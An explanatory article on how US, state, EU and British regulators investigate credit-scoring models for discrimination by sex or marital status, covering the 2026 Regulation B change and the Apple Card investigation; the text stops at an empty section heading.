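# How financial regulators investigate lending models for bias by gender or marital status

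## How a credit model decides, and what counts as discrimination

A credit model is a statistical or machine-learning system that turns an applicant's data into a score, which a lender uses to approve, price or limit credit. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, forbid lenders from discriminating against applicants on a "prohibited basis", which includes sex and marital status. When a woman complains that a lender's model broke this rule, a financial regulator has to work out what happened to her application and whether the law counts it as discrimination. This is difficult because a model that obeys the ban on scoring people by sex or marital status can still produce different results for women and men, or for married and single people.

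### One application, start to finish

Suppose a woman applies for a credit card on her phone. The form asks for her income, her housing costs and perhaps her job. The lender adds a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing from thousands of lenders. For each of her accounts, the report lists when she opened it, the limit, what she owes and any late payments. It also shows bankruptcies, debts that went to collection agencies and recent enquiries by other lenders. It includes her name, birth date and addresses, but has no entry for sex or marital status.

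The model converts these facts into a predicted chance of default, meaning the chance that she will fall seriously behind on the debt within some fixed period. The lender's statisticians build it from past customers whose outcomes they already know. In the traditional version, logistic regression, each fact $x_i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the predicted chance of default is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

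Missed payments raise $p$ and a long clean history lowers it, so strength on one input can make up for weakness on another. Newer machine-learning models replace the weighted sum with a more complex calculation, such as hundreds of small decision trees, but still produce the same kind of number. Lenders usually rescale it so that a higher score means a lower risk.

The lender then sets a cut-off, the score below which it refuses applicants. The Senate banking committee's report on the 1976 amendments to ECOA, a copy of which is in the White House file *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), includes a table of one large retailer's results for spring 1974. The retailer wrote off 6.85 percent of balances a year among customers who scored 180 to 189, 3.00 percent among those who scored 220 to 229, and 1.60 percent among those who scored 260 to 269. A retailer willing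 to accept losses of up to 3 percent in any band would therefore refuse everybody below 220. The cut-off is a judgment by managers, who weigh bad debts against lost sales.

If the applicant clears the cut-off, the lender sets her interest rate or credit limit, often from the same score plus her income and existing debts. Goldman Sachs, which issued the Apple Card, attributed individual decisions to credit score, indebtedness, income, use of existing credit and missed payments, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). A complaint can concern any of these outcomes, so an approved applicant may still object to her limit.

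Staff can change the outcome of an application. A lender may send applications near the cut-off to an underwriter, who can approve someone the model would refuse or refuse someone it would approve. Staff may also look again after a customer objects and raise a limit by hand. An investigator needs to know where these points are, because the model's log won't show what a person did afterwards. These are also the points where staff use their own judgment, and in examinations of other lenders, the New York State Department of Financial Services found staff who had too much latitude in evaluating applications.

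### From the credit manager to the score

Before statistical scoring, credit managers read each application and decided whether to grant credit. They relied on what they called judgment or intuition, which often included false assumptions about whether women could handle money or would keep earning after having children. Lenders began using statistical scoring in the mid-twentieth century, partly to remedy this sort of bias.

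Cost mattered at least as much. A model is expensive to build, but running it on a million applications costs little more than running it on a few hundred. Without that saving, lenders could hardly have offered small card balances to millions of strangers. A model also weighs the same facts the same way every time, while two loan officers may weigh them differently. Staten (2008) told a congressional committee that the spread of scoring was possibly the most significant development in consumer lending in 25 years.

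In 1976, members of the Senate banking committee disagreed about whether credit scoring was fairer than a loan officer's judgment. Some thought scoring inherently discriminatory because it judges each applicant by the statistics of earlier people who resembled her. The majority answered that a carefully built system was less discriminatory than one that relied on the impressions of individual employees, and noted that creditors who used scoring did not seem to have drawn serious complaints. Both points still hold. Scoring removes the loan officer's mood from the decision, but it also judges a person by a group, and how fair that is depends on which facts define the group.

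### Why the 1974 Act covered only sex and marital status

Lenders used to discriminate openly against women. Smithsonian magazine's *How the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Transformed Women’s Economic Power* (2024) reports that a single woman almost always needed a male relative to co-sign a loan, even if she earned more than he did. A married woman could get a card only under her husband's name, and the payment record built up in his file alone, so divorce or his death left her with almost no chance of a loan. Mortgage lenders often ignored a wife's income because they assumed she would become pregnant and stop working. Some would count it only if the couple provided a "baby letter" from her doctor attesting that she had had a hysterectomy or was using birth control.

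Women's organisations gathered thousands of letters about such treatment and secured hearings before the National Commission on Consumer Finance in May 1972. Emily Card, a congressional fellow, then persuaded Senator William Brock to take up the issue. A bank had refused to give her a credit card except in the name of her husband, a graduate student with no income.

The law was narrow in large part because of how Congress passed it. A House subcommittee had drafted a broader bill that also covered race, colour, religion, national origin and age. The Senate attached its own version, limited to sex and marital status, to a bill on bank deposit insurance. House negotiators accepted the whole package, and the House could not vote on the credit provisions separately. Representative Leonor Sullivan, who had backed the broader bill, gave this account in 1975. The House banking committee gave a milder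 but consistent account, saying that the Act passed in the closing days of the session, too late to cover every form of credit discrimination. Congress added the missing traits in 1976, along with income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights.

Congress passed the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974)* to make credit "equally available to all creditworthy customers without regard to sex or marital status". Because this aim is limited to "creditworthy" customers, a lender may treat a risky applicant worse than a safe one, but it may not use an applicant's sex to decide how risky she is.

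### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a prohibited basis. Examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a federal bank supervisor, may find overt evidence of it, such as a written policy that gives one group lower credit limits. Or they may compare similar applicants and find a difference in treatment that the lender can't explain by legitimate factors.

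The FDIC's *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2024) gives an example of comparative evidence. Two couples apply for similar car loans, and both have negative information on their credit reports. The lender discusses the report with the white couple, learns that a court had already cancelled the judgment against them, and approves the loan. It rejects the minority couple without discussing their report. The same reasoning would apply if the applicants were a man and a woman. An unexplained difference in treatment is enough, and the FDIC does not require proof of prejudice or conscious intent to discriminate. It also warns that such differences are more likely among borderline applicants, because staff have more discretion over whether to help them.

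Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms one group more than others without sufficient justification, whether or not the lender intended the harm. The same 2024 manual describes a lender that for ten years made no home loans under $60,000. The rule disproportionately excluded minority applicants because of their incomes or the value of houses where they lived. That disparity alone did not prove a violation. The lender could defend the rule as a business necessity if its reasons were real rather than speculative, and those reasons could include cost and profitability. Even then, the rule could still be unlawful if another policy would serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect.

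The FDIC's *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2025) dropped this second test, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed it from the federal rule, effective July 2026. Some other laws keep a version of it.

### What happens when the lender deletes sex from the model

If sex is not among the inputs, the model can't give different scores to a man and a woman whose inputs are identical. That rules out one direct form of disparate treatment, but not others. An underwriter who overrides the score can usually see the applicant's first name, and a manager could choose an input because it correlates with sex.

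Removing gender from a model's data does not prevent disparate impact, because women's and men's other data may differ. In a hypothetical pool of 100 men and 100 women, 60 men but only 40 women have a mortgage in their own name. If the model approves everyone with such a mortgage and half of the others in each group, it approves 80 men and 70 women.

| | With a mortgage, all approved | Without, half approved | Total approved |
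|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 60 | 20 of 40 | 80 |
| 100 women | 40 | 30 of 60 | 70 |

A woman with a mortgage has the same chance of approval as a man with one, but overall approval rates for women and men still differ by ten percentage points. Having a mortgage is a stand-in variable, a model input that carries information about sex or marital status without directly recording either. Whether the gap is unlawful depends on which law applies, how well having a mortgage predicts repayment, and whether the lender could have used a different input.

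### How marriage shapes a credit file

Credit bureaus keep files on individuals, not households, and couples often put debts in one name. When the New York State Department of Financial Services investigated complaints from Apple Card applicants whose spouses had received better offers, it found that the two spouses typically had different credit scores. In some couples only one partner was on the mortgage, and in others one partner had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Many complainants believed that shared bank accounts and assets entitled them to equal terms, which the regulator called a common misconception.

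Cards for authorised users add to the confusion. An authorised user may spend on someone else's account, but the lender doesn't check her credit history and she generally isn't liable for the debt. (A joint account holder goes through the lender's checks and is fully liable.) The authorised user does build some credit history, though lenders may give it less weight than an account of her own. But her record may suffer if the main holder falls behind on payments, and in a divorce a court may assign her part of the debt.

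The other channel is earnings. A woman who leaves paid work for some years to raise children may come back with a lower income and a shorter recent job history, and a lender can lawfully consider both. With the baby letters, the bank assumed a future gap in work because the applicant was a wife, which is disparate treatment. A model that responds to an actual gap is using a fact about her, so any objection has to be based on disparate impact. Lenders may also choose whether to count only the applicant's own resources or include a spouse's income to which she can reasonably expect access. That choice could matter a great deal to someone with little income of her own.

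Marital status raises a complication that sex does not, because ECOA lets a lender ask about it to establish the lender's legal rights and remedies, for instance where state property law affects what the lender could recover from a couple. The lender may not use the answer to lower its assessment of an applicant's creditworthiness. Since the lender may lawfully have this information on record, an investigator has to find out how it was used.

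### Examination, investigation, lawsuit

Supervisors examine banks routinely, without waiting for a complaint. FDIC examiners first review the bank's structure, past record, loans and markets, and stop there if they see minimal risk. Otherwise they choose products, check whether the bank's own controls deal with the risks, and settle on "focal points", each a particular combination of product, market, decision centre, period and groups to compare. One focal point might compare women with men in one year's card approvals at one office. A bank's use of credit scoring can trigger statistical analysis. However, the procedures emphasise race and national origin in home lending, so a problem with married women's card limits could plausibly go unnoticed until somebody complains. Routine examinations also take account of complaints, through a question about any since the last visit in the FDIC's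 *Fair Lending Scope and Conclusions Memorandum*, which examiners fill in.

When investigating a complaint, the regulator first asks the lender to explain its decision on the applicant who complained, then decides whether to test the lender's decisions on everyone who applied in the same period. The two inquiries can have different results. A lender may have a sound explanation for refusing one woman even though its model disadvantages women overall, or its model may be fair but an employee ignored it.

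Applicants can sue a lender themselves, individually or as a group. They have to prove their own case, but they can use court procedure to demand the lender's credit standards. The 1976 amendments let an individual applicant recover her actual losses plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages. For a class action, they capped punitive damages at $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. Congress extended the time limit for suing to five years in 2010. Under the 1976 law, if an agency brings enforcement proceedings within the time limit, a victim of the same discrimination may sue up to a year after those proceedings begin.

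## Which discrimination rules apply to a complaint

An investigator who receives a complaint about a credit model must first determine which law applies, because that determines what evidence matters. Suppose a model gives low scores to people who have held their current job for less than two years. The lender then refuses more women than men, because more of the women have recently returned to work after raising children. If the law covers only disparate treatment, the investigator needs evidence about why the lender used job length. If it also covers disparate impact, the investigator can start from the difference in approval rates, and the lender can later give its reasons as a defence. A refusal that is lawful under ECOA can still violate the law of the applicant's state.

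### The 2026 change to Regulation B

From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", its name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that replaced this language, and the change took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. The Bureau had received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it as proposed. (The Federal Reserve Board still writes the ECOA rule for some car dealers, so a complaint about dealer finance calls for a look at the Board's own version.)

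The Bureau relied on a test from *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 Supreme Court case about housing. The Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions, not just the mindset of the people acting, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, covers acts that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act covers acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA, which makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of a listed trait, has no similar phrase. The Bureau compared ECOA's wording with a provision in the federal law on age discrimination at work that also lacks such a phrase. In 2005, Supreme Court justices who disagreed about the rest of that law agreed that this provision did not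 cover disparate impact.

Consumer groups answered that the phrase "on the basis of" covers effects. The Supreme Court used it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that first recognised disparate impact in employment, and Congress wrote ECOA three years later. The Bureau replied that the Court used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably in *Griggs*, so the choice of words shows little. The groups also pointed to ECOA's section on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. This seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau answered that the section may refer to degrees of intent, from recklessness to deliberate purpose. That reading is possible, but not the most natural one.

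The Bureau has more trouble with another part of the Fair Housing Act, section 805, which makes it unlawful "to discriminate against any person" in home-loan transactions because of sex and other listed traits. This wording is close to ECOA's and doesn't mention effects, yet the Court held in 2015 that section 805 covers disparate impact. The Bureau distinguished section 805 from ECOA by pointing to an exemption that lets property appraisers consider factors other than the listed traits, which would be pointless if the section covered only disparate treatment. ECOA's exemptions instead allow lenders to do things that might otherwise count as disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status to establish the lender's legal rights. The difference is real, but the Bureau concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption well after it first enacted section 805. The Court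 also said little about why section 805 covers disparate impact, so a judge could reasonably apply the decision to ECOA or decline to.

### The case from 1976 and from decades of practice

The best evidence for the older reading is the Senate banking committee's report on the 1976 amendments. The committee wrote that courts and agencies were free to "look at the effects of a creditor's practices" as well as at motives, and that they should use *Griggs* as a guide. A House report supported the same reading. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote all the ECOA rules at the time, relied on these reports when it put the effects test into Regulation B.

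Opponents of the 2026 rule also cited a hearing held before the 1974 Act passed. At the time, the bill defined "discriminate" as making an "invidious distinction". A witness warned that courts might take this to require some degree of intent, and the subcommittee dropped the definition.

In 1994, eight federal bodies jointly accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the first lawsuit against the rule. Members of Congress introduced bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have required evidence of intent in addition to statistics, but neither passed. The failed bills are weak evidence of Congress's view, since Congress can let a bill die for many reasons.

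The Bureau gave the committee reports little weight because a report is not a law. Supporters of the rule added that the key words date from 1974, two years before the reports. But the Bureau itself says that Congress re-enacted all of ECOA in 1976, which weakens the supporters' objection because the committees were explaining a text that Congress was about to pass again.

Courts have not settled whether ECOA covers disparate impact. When Congress amended the Fair Housing Act in 1988, all nine federal appeals courts that had considered the question agreed that the Act covered disparate impact, and the Supreme Court later took this as a sign that Congress approved. For ECOA, the Bureau counted two appeals courts that accepted disparate impact and two that assumed it without deciding. One of the first two accepted it in *Miller v. American Express* (1982), after the company cancelled a woman's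 supplementary card because her husband, the main cardholder, had died. The Supreme Court vacated the other court's decision on different grounds. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against many lenders that are not banks, has since stated that no appeals court has accepted disparate impact under ECOA, which is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's count.

The Bureau worries that lenders who fear disparate-impact liability will weigh applicants' protected traits when they set policy, or will avoid new models that could widen access to credit. Opponents of the Bureau's position say that it gave no examples of lenders doing this, and that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decision.

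The Bureau probably has the better textual argument, and the Supreme Court puts text first, but the history favours the Bureau's opponents. Since the Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), judges need not defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. An applicant who sues a lender can therefore still argue that ECOA covers disparate impact, although a federal investigator bound by the Bureau's rule cannot.

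### Neutral criteria chosen with intent

Under the Bureau's new commentary, neutral criteria still violate ECOA, but only if they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on those characteristics. An investigator must therefore show both that an input carries information about sex or marital status and that the lender chose or used it for that reason. A memo in which a manager proposed the two-year job rule as a way to avoid lending to young mothers would be strong evidence. If software picked job length from hundreds of candidate inputs because it predicted default, there may have been no such intention.

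Many cases will fall somewhere in between. A lender may learn from its own testing that the job rule leads it to refuse more women, but keep the rule because it reduces losses. That knowledge alone probably doesn't show a discriminatory purpose. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a preference for veterans in state jobs although nearly all veterans were men. The Court asked whether the legislature had acted because of the harm to women or merely in spite of it. *Feeney* concerned the Constitution, not ECOA, but the FTC cites it as a guide to when a neutral policy hides a discriminatory purpose. It also cites *Arlington Heights* (1977), which lists circumstantial evidence of such a purpose, including the events leading up to a decision and departures from normal procedure. In a lending case, an investigator might ask whether the lender adopted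 the job rule without its usual model review, or whether managers changed their explanation for it after the complaint arrived.

Statistics remain relevant to intent. The Justice Department's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), a legal opinion written for the FTC and dated 12 June, reaches the same conclusion about ECOA as the Bureau, but accepts in a passage the FTC quotes that disparate impacts may sometimes suggest intentional discrimination. Industry commenters asked the Bureau to state that statistical imbalances alone cannot establish disparate treatment, but it declined and left the question to the courts. The Bureau also declined to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' demographics to test their own compliance, because it said the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

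The new wording covers intent to advantage a group as well as intent to disadvantage one. A lender that changes its model to approve more women may therefore face a complaint from a man.

### Specific rules that survive

The 2026 rule did not change most of Regulation B, including several provisions that affect women and married applicants. A lender may not discount income because it comes from part-time work, but it may consider the amount and whether the income is likely to continue. It may not use statistics about how likely a group of people is to have children, or assume that having children will reduce an applicant's income. A lender that considers credit history must, if the applicant asks, consider a spouse's or former spouse's account when she can show that it reflects her own creditworthiness.

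An investigator should check these rules early. If a model multiplies part-time earnings by 0.8 only because they are part-time, that alone may be a violation, even if the investigator has not compared approval rates or proved that anyone meant to harm women. The two-year job rule does not break any of these prohibitions on its face, so a complaint about it under ECOA would depend on proof of intent.

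### The lawsuits against the rule

Two groups of plaintiffs have asked federal courts to strike the rule down. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three others sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. They defend the older reading of ECOA and argue that the Bureau identified no real problem with the old rule and ignored evidence that the new one would do harm. They also object to the procedure, because the Bureau allowed 32 days for comments, a period that included Thanksgiving, and did not analyze the effects on small businesses, which they say the law required. They also claim that the Bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, did not hold the post lawfully and so could not issue the rule.

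Two of the four plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, earn money from fair-lending testing. BLDS does statistical analyses for lenders, and SolasAI sells software that detects and reduces disparities in credit models. Both say they have lost work as lenders responded to the new rule. Such losses help show that the rule has injured them, which plaintiffs must do before a federal court will hear their case. Both companies also have a commercial reason to want disparate-impact testing to continue, so their claims about how well it works deserve some caution, but this interest does not weaken the argument about what Congress meant in 1976.

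The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, which might have kept the rule from taking effect during the case. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, both sides agreed to seek a decision on written legal arguments, without a trial, and Judge Beryl Howell set a schedule for those arguments that runs into January 2027.

The second case began in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the plaintiffs are the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations. Like the first group, they also challenge changes to the rules on discouraging people from applying and on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Neither court had ruled by early December 2026.

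If a court sets the rule aside, the old language would presumably return to Regulation B. That would not automatically expose lenders to damages for decisions made while the rule was in effect, because ECOA protects a lender that followed an official rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. Investigators should therefore record the date of each decision, since identical refusals in June and August 2026 could have different legal consequences.

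### What federal agencies still enforce

Federal agencies began to withdraw from disparate impact before the Bureau changed its rule. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability under any law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact. The FDIC followed in August, and OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025) quotes its new policy of assessing discrimination "only through evidence of disparate treatment". The FDIC applies this policy to both ECOA and the Fair Housing Act, although the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact.

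The FTC joined them on 7 August 2026. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* commits the agency to bring no more disparate-impact claims in any context. The FTC also gave up the theory, which it had used against car dealers since 2022, that unequal results could be an "unfair" practice under general consumer-protection law. It voted 2 to 0 to approve the statement, along with agreements that relaxed or changed some obligations from three earlier cases against car dealers or people connected with them.

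The FTC still intends to bring disparate-treatment cases under ECOA, and to check whether seemingly neutral policies hide an intent to discriminate, but it is sceptical of the usual statistical methods. It called the standard method of estimating race from surnames and addresses "dodgy". It also listed the four-fifths rule among other "suspect" methods. Under that rule, a success rate below 80 percent of the comparison group's is a warning sign. The FTC's main objection to the surname method is that investigators have to infer who belongs to which group before they can infer discrimination. The same objection would apply to estimating sex from first names.

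A complaint to a federal agency can still succeed if a lender's staff treated a woman worse than a similar man, or if managers chose a model input in order to exclude married women. If the only evidence is that a model built without intent to discriminate approves fewer women, no federal agency named here is likely to pursue the complaint. The applicant would have to sue the lender herself or turn to a state authority.

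### Home loans and state law

For a home loan, the applicant can also use the Fair Housing Act, which covers sex and "familial status" (pregnancy and households with children under 18) but not marital status. A woman refused a mortgage because of a gap in employment could argue under the Act that rejecting applicants for such gaps has a disparate impact on women, but a single man who thinks the lender favours married couples would have to rely on ECOA or state law. The Department of Housing and Urban Development enforces the Act, but Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026) lists the department among the federal agencies that have rejected or stepped back from disparate impact. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, generally within two years.

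State law matters more for credit cards, car loans and other borrowing unrelated to a home. The Bureau acknowledged that it had no authority to tell lenders how to comply with state laws, and the FTC noted that its policy statement does not override them. If the same conduct violates both ECOA and state law, an applicant can collect damages under either one, but not both.

New York's Human Rights Law bars credit discrimination by sex and marital status. When the New York State Department of Financial Services investigated the Apple Card, it looked for both disparate treatment and disparate impact. New Jersey, whose Law Against Discrimination also covers sex and marital status, has gone further in spelling out the test for disparate impact. In December 2025, its Division on Civil Rights adopted detailed rules that apply to lending, jobs and housing. A New Jersey investigator examining the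 two-year job rule could start with the gap in approval rates and then ask the lender to justify the rule.

Massachusetts also bars lenders from denying credit because of sex or marital status. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the state's attorney general that included disparate impact, which doesn't require proof of intent. According to the attorney general, Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The allegations concerned race, but an input such as job length could also have a disparate impact on women.

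But state protection is uneven. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to businesses generally and covers sex and marital status, but the state's supreme court held in 2005 that a neutral policy does not violate the act merely by having unequal effects.

### The European Union

European Union law has covered both kinds of discrimination by sex in credit since the 2004 goods and services directive (2004/113/EC). The directive's terms are direct discrimination for disparate treatment and indirect discrimination for disparate impact. An investigator does not have to prove intent for either. A neutral rule that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim. The two-year job rule could therefore be indirect discrimination if the lender could predict default about as well another way.

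A Finnish case shows how direct discrimination can arise in a credit model. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against the lender Svea Ekonomi, whose scoring system had refused a man credit for an online purchase. The system gave men fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The tribunal found that the man would have received the credit had he been a woman or a Swedish speaker, and barred the lender from continuing the practice. The lender's evidence that these groups defaulted at different rates did not justify judging him by other men's records. Under ECOA, too, scoring men and women differently would be disparate treatment.

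The 2004 directive does not list marital status. A rule that disadvantages married people breaks it only if the rule also disadvantages one sex. The new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, may cover marital status. It bars discrimination against consumers legally resident in the EU on any ground referred to in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. That article names sex and many other traits but not marital status. Because its list begins with "any ground such as", a court could add it. Lenders may still offer different terms when objective criteria justify them. Directives take effect through national legislation, so an investigator has to work from the law of the member state, which may protect more traits.

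The EU's AI Act adds duties for lenders and for the companies that build their models, but it contains no separate test for discrimination. It classes most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as "high-risk", so they must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The records could help an investigator who is applying the 2004 directive. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring, so an investigator should confirm the date in force before demanding records under the Act.

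### Great Britain

In England, Wales and Scotland, the Equality Act 2010 bars lenders from discriminating by sex, directly or indirectly, when they provide services to the public. Marriage and civil partnership are also protected characteristics under the Act, but section 28 excludes them from the part on services. A woman whose lender gave her a lower credit limit because she is married therefore can't claim marriage discrimination under that part. She may be able to claim sex discrimination if the lender treats married men better, or if its rule about married applicants puts women at a particular disadvantage and the lender can't justify it.

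Applicants enforce these rights mainly in the county court, or in the sheriff court in Scotland. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate and bring legal action. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates consumer lenders, does not enforce the Equality Act, but it can act under its own Consumer Duty. Since 2023, this duty has required firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether some groups do worse than others.

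| Law | Protected trait | Available test | Main enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: ECOA and Regulation B | Sex and marital status | Disparate treatment, including intentional use of stand-in variables; private plaintiffs can still argue for disparate impact | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, bank supervisors, FTC, Justice Department, applicants |
| US: Fair Housing Act (home loans) | Sex and familial status, not marital status | Disparate treatment and disparate impact, the latter now mainly in private lawsuits | Department of Housing and Urban Development, Justice Department, applicants |
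| New York | Sex and marital status | Disparate treatment; the state's financial regulator has also tested for disparate impact | Division of Human Rights, Department of Financial Services, applicants |
| New Jersey | Sex and marital status | Disparate treatment and disparate impact | Division on Civil Rights, applicants |
| Massachusetts | Sex and marital status | Disparate treatment; the attorney general has also alleged disparate impact | Commission Against Discrimination, attorney general, applicants |
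| EU: 2004 goods and services directive | Sex | Direct and indirect discrimination | National courts and equality bodies |
| EU: Consumer Credit Directive | Sex; marital status uncertain | Discrimination in the conditions for credit, with an allowance for objective criteria | National authorities and courts |
| Great Britain: Equality Act 2010, services | Sex, not marriage or civil partnership | Direct and indirect discrimination | Applicants, Equality and Human Rights Commission |

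## From complaint to investigation: the Apple Card case

People who complain about a credit model usually have a disappointing result and a suspicion about its cause. To test the suspicion, an investigator has to identify the decision behind the result, choose whom to compare the applicant with, and find records that would show a difference. The best-known complaint of this kind was about the Apple Card, which Apple and Goldman Sachs launched in August 2019.

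### The tweets

On 7 November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson began a series of tweets calling the Apple Card sexist. His credit limit was 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where most of what either spouse earns during the marriage legally belongs to both. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak then wrote that his own limit was 10 times his wife's, as Wieczner and Morris reported in *The Apple Card’s Algorithm Goes Both Ways on Women’s Credit Limits* (2019).

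A few days later, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019) gave her side in *About the Apple Card*. She had held credit in the United States for far longer than her husband, had a higher credit score, had no debts, and had never paid late. Customer service staff told her, "It's just the algorithm." A manager who knew about the tweets then said her limit would rise to match her husband's, but did not really explain why.

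By then New York's top banking regulator, Linda Lacewell, had announced an investigation. She did so over the weekend after the first tweets, according to The Financial Brand, a trade publication. The regulator set out to determine whether the algorithm "violates state law on the basis of sex", as quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2019). The New York State Department of Financial Services had authority over the case because the Goldman bank that issued the card has a New York charter.

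### Narrowing the question

The department's question was too broad to test as it stood, partly because Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's experience involved at least three decisions, which may have had different causes. Goldman set her original limit. It refused to increase the limit when she asked, according to RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019). Later, a manager agreed to raise it. At the time, Goldman made new customers wait six months for an increase, and the card was only three months old, so this policy would have barred every customer. The policy could explain the refusal even if the model played no part in it. The original limit is much better evidence of how the model treated her.

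Next, the investigator needs someone to compare her with. Men who applied at about the same time with similar incomes, debts and payment histories would be better comparisons than her husband, whose credit file may have looked quite different from hers.

The investigator must also choose a product and a period, as examiners do when they select a focal point. Under the FDIC's *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, examiners consider which products have records good enough for a reliable analysis. They may also analyze offices separately if each makes its own credit decisions. For the Apple Card, a sensible period ran from the launch in August to the first complaints in November. After that, Goldman began changing limits in response to the publicity, and those changes could have hidden an earlier gap.

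The cause could be the model, a policy, a member of staff or a mistake in the applicant's data. Mistakes are common enough to check for early. The New York State Department of Financial Services cites a 2013 FTC report that found errors in 5 percent of consumers' credit reports serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. As for policies, Goldman for some months gave a "second look" to certain applicants with little or no credit history whom it would otherwise have refused. It considered their past purchases of Apple devices, and gave those it approved a limit of at most $2,500. Someone who complained about a $2,500 limit might therefore have run into this cap, whatever the main model predicted about her. (Goldman ended the programme because the purchase data did not make its decisions more accurate, and the department found no violation in it.)

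The complaint now becomes two questions. The first is whether women who applied for an Apple Card in New York between August and early November 2019 got lower limits than men with similar finances, which would suggest disparate treatment. The second is whether women as a group got lower limits than men, which could suggest disparate impact, and if so, which input or rule was responsible.

The New York investigation took 16 months. The Federal Reserve tells consumers that it usually investigates a complaint within 60 days, but that a complaint about credit discrimination may take several months.

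### What to ask the lender for

The FDIC's *Fair Lending* appendix for examiners lists in detail what to obtain from a lender that uses credit scoring. Most of the list is just as useful for investigating a complaint.

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Every application in the period, including refusals and withdrawals | Whether women and men got different results, and at what stage |
| Each version of the model, with the dates of changes and the reasons for them | Which version scored the complainant, and how the lender built it |
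| The inputs as the model received them | Whether the data were correct and produce the recorded score |
| Cut-offs and rules for setting limits | Whether a policy caused the result |
| Overrides and later changes by staff | Whether employees made more exceptions for one group |
| Earlier complaints and the lender's replies | Whether others had the same problem, and whom the lender helped |
| The lender's own fairness tests | What the lender knew, and what it did about it |

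Data on refused applications matter because data on open accounts can look fair when the lender's decisions were not. Suppose a lender refuses most women with short credit histories, then gives the women it accepts the same limits as men. Anyone who looked only at its customers would see no gap in credit limits. If the lender has no record of sex, the application data should also include first names, because investigators may have to estimate sex from them.

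Investigators need the inputs as they stood at the time of the decision. A credit report changes whenever someone opens an account or pays down a balance, so a report from six months later may not explain the original limit. With the stored inputs and the right version of the model, an investigator can rerun the calculation. If the new score differs from the recorded one, the lender may have supplied the wrong version, or the data may have changed.

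Staff can override the model by approving an applicant who scores below the cut-off (a low-side override) or refusing one who scores above it (a high-side override). The FDIC tells examiners to get the number of each and any instructions staff were given about them. It also tells them to check whether the lender handled requests to reconsider refusals consistently across groups. The same check makes sense for credit limits. If a bank raised limits for most of the men who complained but few of the women who did, that would be evidence of disparate treatment even if its model was fair.

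Transcripts of customer service calls may also be worth requesting. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) quotes Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies, as saying that firms using AI tools may now have transcripts of every call, and that examiners could ask for them. The article also cites a Reuters report that federal examiners now routinely ask banks where they use AI in lending, which vendors they rely on and what human oversight they have. A bank that has been through such an examination should be able to list its models quickly.

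### The lender's own tests

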